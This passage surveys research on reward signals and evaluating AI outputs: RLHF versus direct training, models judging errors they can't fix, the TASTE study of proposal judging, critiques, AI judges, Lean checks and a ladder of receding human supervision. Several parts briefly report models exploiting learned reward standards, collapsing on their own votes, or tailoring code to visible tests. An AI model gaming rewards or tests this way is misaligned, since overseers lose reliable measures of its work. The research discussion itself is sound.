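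Under ideal conditions, RLHF provably gains nothing over direct training. Every policy π defines a reward, log π(y|x), the logarithm of the probability it gives a response. If the reward model can represent all of these rewards and no others, and each stage of training finds its true optimum, RLHF and direct training arrive at the same policy, whatever responses the data cover.

In practice, though, the longer route did better when Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO for both routes so that a difference between algorithms couldn't explain the result. For the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the highest and lowest. GPT-4o preferred the resulting summaries to those from direct training, and the lead in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 points as the researchers varied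 the amount of data. The longer route also improved a policy already trained directly on the same comparisons.

They then tested several explanations. Both routes used the same penalty on drift, so a better penalty couldn't account for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that extra samples simply make optimisation easier. They agree with Song and colleagues that direct training's need for better coverage explains part of the difference in general, but doubt that it explains all of it.

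They favour the explanation that the standard for a good summary is simpler than the skill of writing one. In their comparison to a maze, a person can judge a route knowing only that it should reach the exit without passing through a wall, but to walk the maze from any starting point they need to know the right direction at every square. A network can learn the simple standard from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best by some simple standard, whereas direct training has to search among all policies.

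One piece of evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries about as well as one as large as the policy. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the benefit would disappear if judging were as complicated as writing, and they tested this in two ways.

- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. The longer route then raised the win rate by only about one percentage point.
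- They replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score that measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one particular human-written summary. To predict this score, a reward model would have to know the human summary for each post, and a model that knew it could simply copy it. The longer route gave no improvement. A second pass of direct training did raise the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

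They expect the benefit to disappear with unlimited data too, because the comparisons would then be enough to determine the best policy directly.

These experiments support the claim that a network can learn a standard more easily than a skill, at least for summaries judged mainly by GPT-4o. They don't show that the standard is right. If evaluators are biased towards length, a reward model would quickly learn to prefer longer responses, because that standard is very simple. Conversely, the ROUGE-L scores contained no errors of judgment, but the reward model still gave no advantage. A gap between generation and verification can therefore make training more efficient without making the evaluator more competent.

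### Whether models can judge what they can't fix

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the link between judging and doing in language models. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming and mathematics, and had another model write four faulty versions of each, for 2,000 in total. Each version had a different kind of error, such as swapping cause and effect or leaving out a crucial detail.

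Two models then tried to improve every answer, once without help and once with feedback explaining how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash removed 86.3% of the errors without help and 95.6% with feedback. Qwen3-8B, the smaller model, removed 42.7% without help and 77.9% with feedback.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested judging on cases in which Qwen had fixed an error with feedback but failed without it. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to choose between the two attempts, counting the corrected version as the right choice. Gemini was right 87.7% of the time on prompts where it had been able to fix the same error unaided, and 72.2% of the time on prompts where it had needed feedback.

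The difference of 15.5 points suggests that a model's weaknesses in doing a task carry over into judging it. The lower figure shows that a model can still sometimes judge correctly where it fails to do the task. The figures don't prove that one ability depends on the other, since some errors may be harder both to fix and to notice.

Judges found it much harder to assess revisions by a model close to their own ability. The table covers cases in which only the revision made with feedback removed the planted error.

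| Model that revised the answers | Judge | How often the judge chose the corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, a somewhat stronger model | 54.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash | 54.4% |

A tie counted as a mistake, so these figures don't mean that the judge preferred the faulty version in all the remaining cases.

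The judge chose an original answer over a copy that differed only by one planted error at least 96% of the time, for every kind of error. But a revision changes many things at once, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found signs that the judge gave too much weight to style. A better-formatted answer that still contained the error could beat a plainer, correct one.

On complaints from real conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the revision that had addressed the user's complaint in only 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. These results are weaker evidence because the researchers used a model to decide which revisions had succeeded. Its judgments agreed closely with a human check on the planted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81) but only loosely on the real complaints (0.24). A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

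The researchers had hoped to check the comparisons by hand, but a small trial showed that people found them extremely difficult. The answers were long, the differences were small, and the subjects required many kinds of expertise. The assumption that people can easily compare two answers seems false for this material.

### Judging research proposals

Research proposals are a harder test because nobody can look up the right answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5.

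The researchers' first preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Baig et al. then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. It was between 42% and 59% for every other confidence level and for all judgments made before discussion, so discussion helped mainly where researchers ended up sure of their view.

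The final test keeps only confident judgments in which one proposal scored at least two points more than the other, leaving 92 pairs. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues drew scores at random from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who set the label. These scores matched the label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues report 83% agreement.

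The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and one of the 19 might reach 60% by luck. But Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly, and longer reasoning also improved its results when it scored proposals one at a time, so luck probably isn't the whole explanation.

Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to. On 18 pairs written for the same question, accuracy rose by 17 points when Baig and colleagues removed the question. Better instructions might therefore close part of the gap.

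The human figure also overstates how well experts agree about proposals in general, because it covers only pairs on which at least one expert had a clear and confident preference. It measures agreement rather than correctness, since nobody carried out the proposed research. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before discussion, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each.

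A model wrote every proposal in *TASTE*, and models then struggled to tell which ones experts preferred. This doesn't show that producing a good proposal is easier than judging one, because a model can write 135 proposals of mixed quality without being able to pick out the best.

### Written critiques

When people can't judge a response well enough on their own, a model can help by pointing out flaws in the response. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders and colleagues (2022) gave labellers critiques written by a model. The labellers found more flaws at every level of severity, with the largest increase in minor ones. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used, and the work took them little extra time. They also rated the answers lower, which suggests that the critiques changed their overall opinion as well as the number of flaws they listed.

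Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment gives newer evidence that judges do better when they know which error to look for. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right only slightly more than half the time when it compared Gemini 3 Flash's revisions without being told about the planted error. When the same model was given a description of the error and its correction, its verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the error agreed closely with those of human checkers. However, the second task involved judging a single flaw rather than overall quality. The description was also sure to be right, because the model that planted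 the error had written it.

Critiques mainly help evaluators who would otherwise miss a difference between answers and have no preference. They can also correct a systematic error, such as a preference for a fluent answer that contains a false claim. They don't help with flaws that the critic also misses. The critic in the 2022 experiment had learned from the same pool of labellers that it assisted, so it may have missed some of the same flaws they did. A critic that gives every evaluator the same false objection can even lead them all to make the same mistake, when their mistakes would otherwise have varied.

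Some newer systems build critiques into training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, describes DeepSeekMath V2, which writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language. A second model checks each proof for correctness, completeness and rigour, and the first model earns reward for resolving the flaws it identifies.

### AI judges

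A model can also replace the human evaluator. AI judges are cheap enough to run on every response that a policy generates during training, and they can apply the same checklist each time, which reduces the random error that comes from tired or hurried people applying a standard unevenly.

Asking the same judge several times can reduce random error further. Yang and colleagues describe ZeroGUI, which trains agents to operate computer programs. Its judge looks at screenshots of what the agent did, ignores the agent's own claim to have succeeded, and gives a reward only if it judges the attempt successful every time. If a judge wrongly accepts a failed attempt 20% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will accept the attempt four times in a row only 0.16% of the time. But this rule also rejects more successful attempts, because a judge that accepts 90% of them when asked once will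 accept one four times in a row only 66% of the time.

Repeating a judgment doesn't correct a systematic error. If the screenshots make a failed attempt look successful, the judge may accept it every time. A panel of different models has the same problem to the extent that they learned from similar text and share biases. Ye and colleagues found that a small model's judgments held back a larger model more than the small model's flawed demonstrations did. The results for Gemini and Qwen suggest why the difference in ability matters.

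Some methods use no separate judge and instead reward the answer that the model gives most often. This works only if the most common answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time but one wrong answer 50% of the time, this rule will teach it to always give the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues report that such training can improve a model at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes.

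### Mechanical checks

A program can sometimes check a response without imitating anyone's judgment. For example, if a proof is written in the formal language Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules and accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) mentions news of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero. No mathematician had proved it, so nobody could have demonstrated a proof for a model to imitate, but a program such as Lean could check one.

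A person now has much less to check than the full proof. They don't have to follow the argument, but they do have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. To do that, they read a few lines and the definitions those lines rely on.

Those lines matter because a small change can make a famous problem trivial. If the statement covered only numbers with a real part above 1, where mathematicians have long known that the zeta function is never zero, Lean would correctly accept a proof of it. A mistake can also make the statement false. The best-known formula for the zeta function is an infinite sum that works only when the real part is above 1, and Lean's standard library gives the sum the value 0 everywhere else. If the statement defined the function with that formula, a model could easily "disprove" the hypothesis using one of these false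 zeros.

Yang and colleagues point out that the kernel can accept a proof of a theorem that was mistranslated from ordinary language, and that a check can run out of time on a correct proof. But random error, indifference and persuasion can't affect a mechanical check of whether a proof establishes the formal statement. Human judgment is still needed to choose a statement worth proving and to write it down accurately.

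Tests of computer programs give weaker assurance, because they cover only some inputs. One precaution is to keep some tests hidden. Yang and colleagues describe RLEF, a method in which a model revises its program after seeing the results of public tests and is rewarded only if the program also passes private ones. This makes it harder for the model to tailor its code to particular test cases. Hidden tests don't help if both sets leave out the same requirement, as they might if their author never thought to check that active accounts survive a deletion.

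### How far human supervision has receded

Yang and colleagues arrange current methods on a ladder with five levels, according to how much of training still needs regular human input.

| Level | What guides training | A risk at this level |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | People supply an answer or judgment for each example | Expert judgments are expensive, and people may be unable to assess hard tasks |
| L1 | A reward model, checklist or AI judge applies human standards to many responses | The policy exploits errors in the learned standard |
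| L2 | Rewards come from the model's confidence, agreement among its answers, stored references or observable results | The model reinforces its own mistakes, or the tests are incomplete |
| L3 | The system also generates or adapts its own tasks and environments | The tasks are invalid, repetitive or of the wrong difficulty |
| L4 | Rewards, tasks and policy develop together, while people set goals and safety limits and carry out independent checks | The parts adapt to one another without improving by any outside measure |

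Standard RLHF uses both L0, since people make the comparisons, and L1, since a reward model reuses them. L2 includes Lean proofs and program tests, but also rewards for confidence, which may have little connection with correctness. A higher level therefore means less routine human work, but it doesn't mean the reward is more reliable. Yang and colleagues use L4 as an ideal to mark the end of the ladder.

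Progress has been fastest in mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers. Creative writing and open-ended questions often have several good answers, so training still relies on human preferences or on models trained to predict them. The same is largely true of research plans. Training could reward models for agreeing with one another about which plan is best, but the results of *TASTE* give little reason to expect them to agree on the plan experts prefer.
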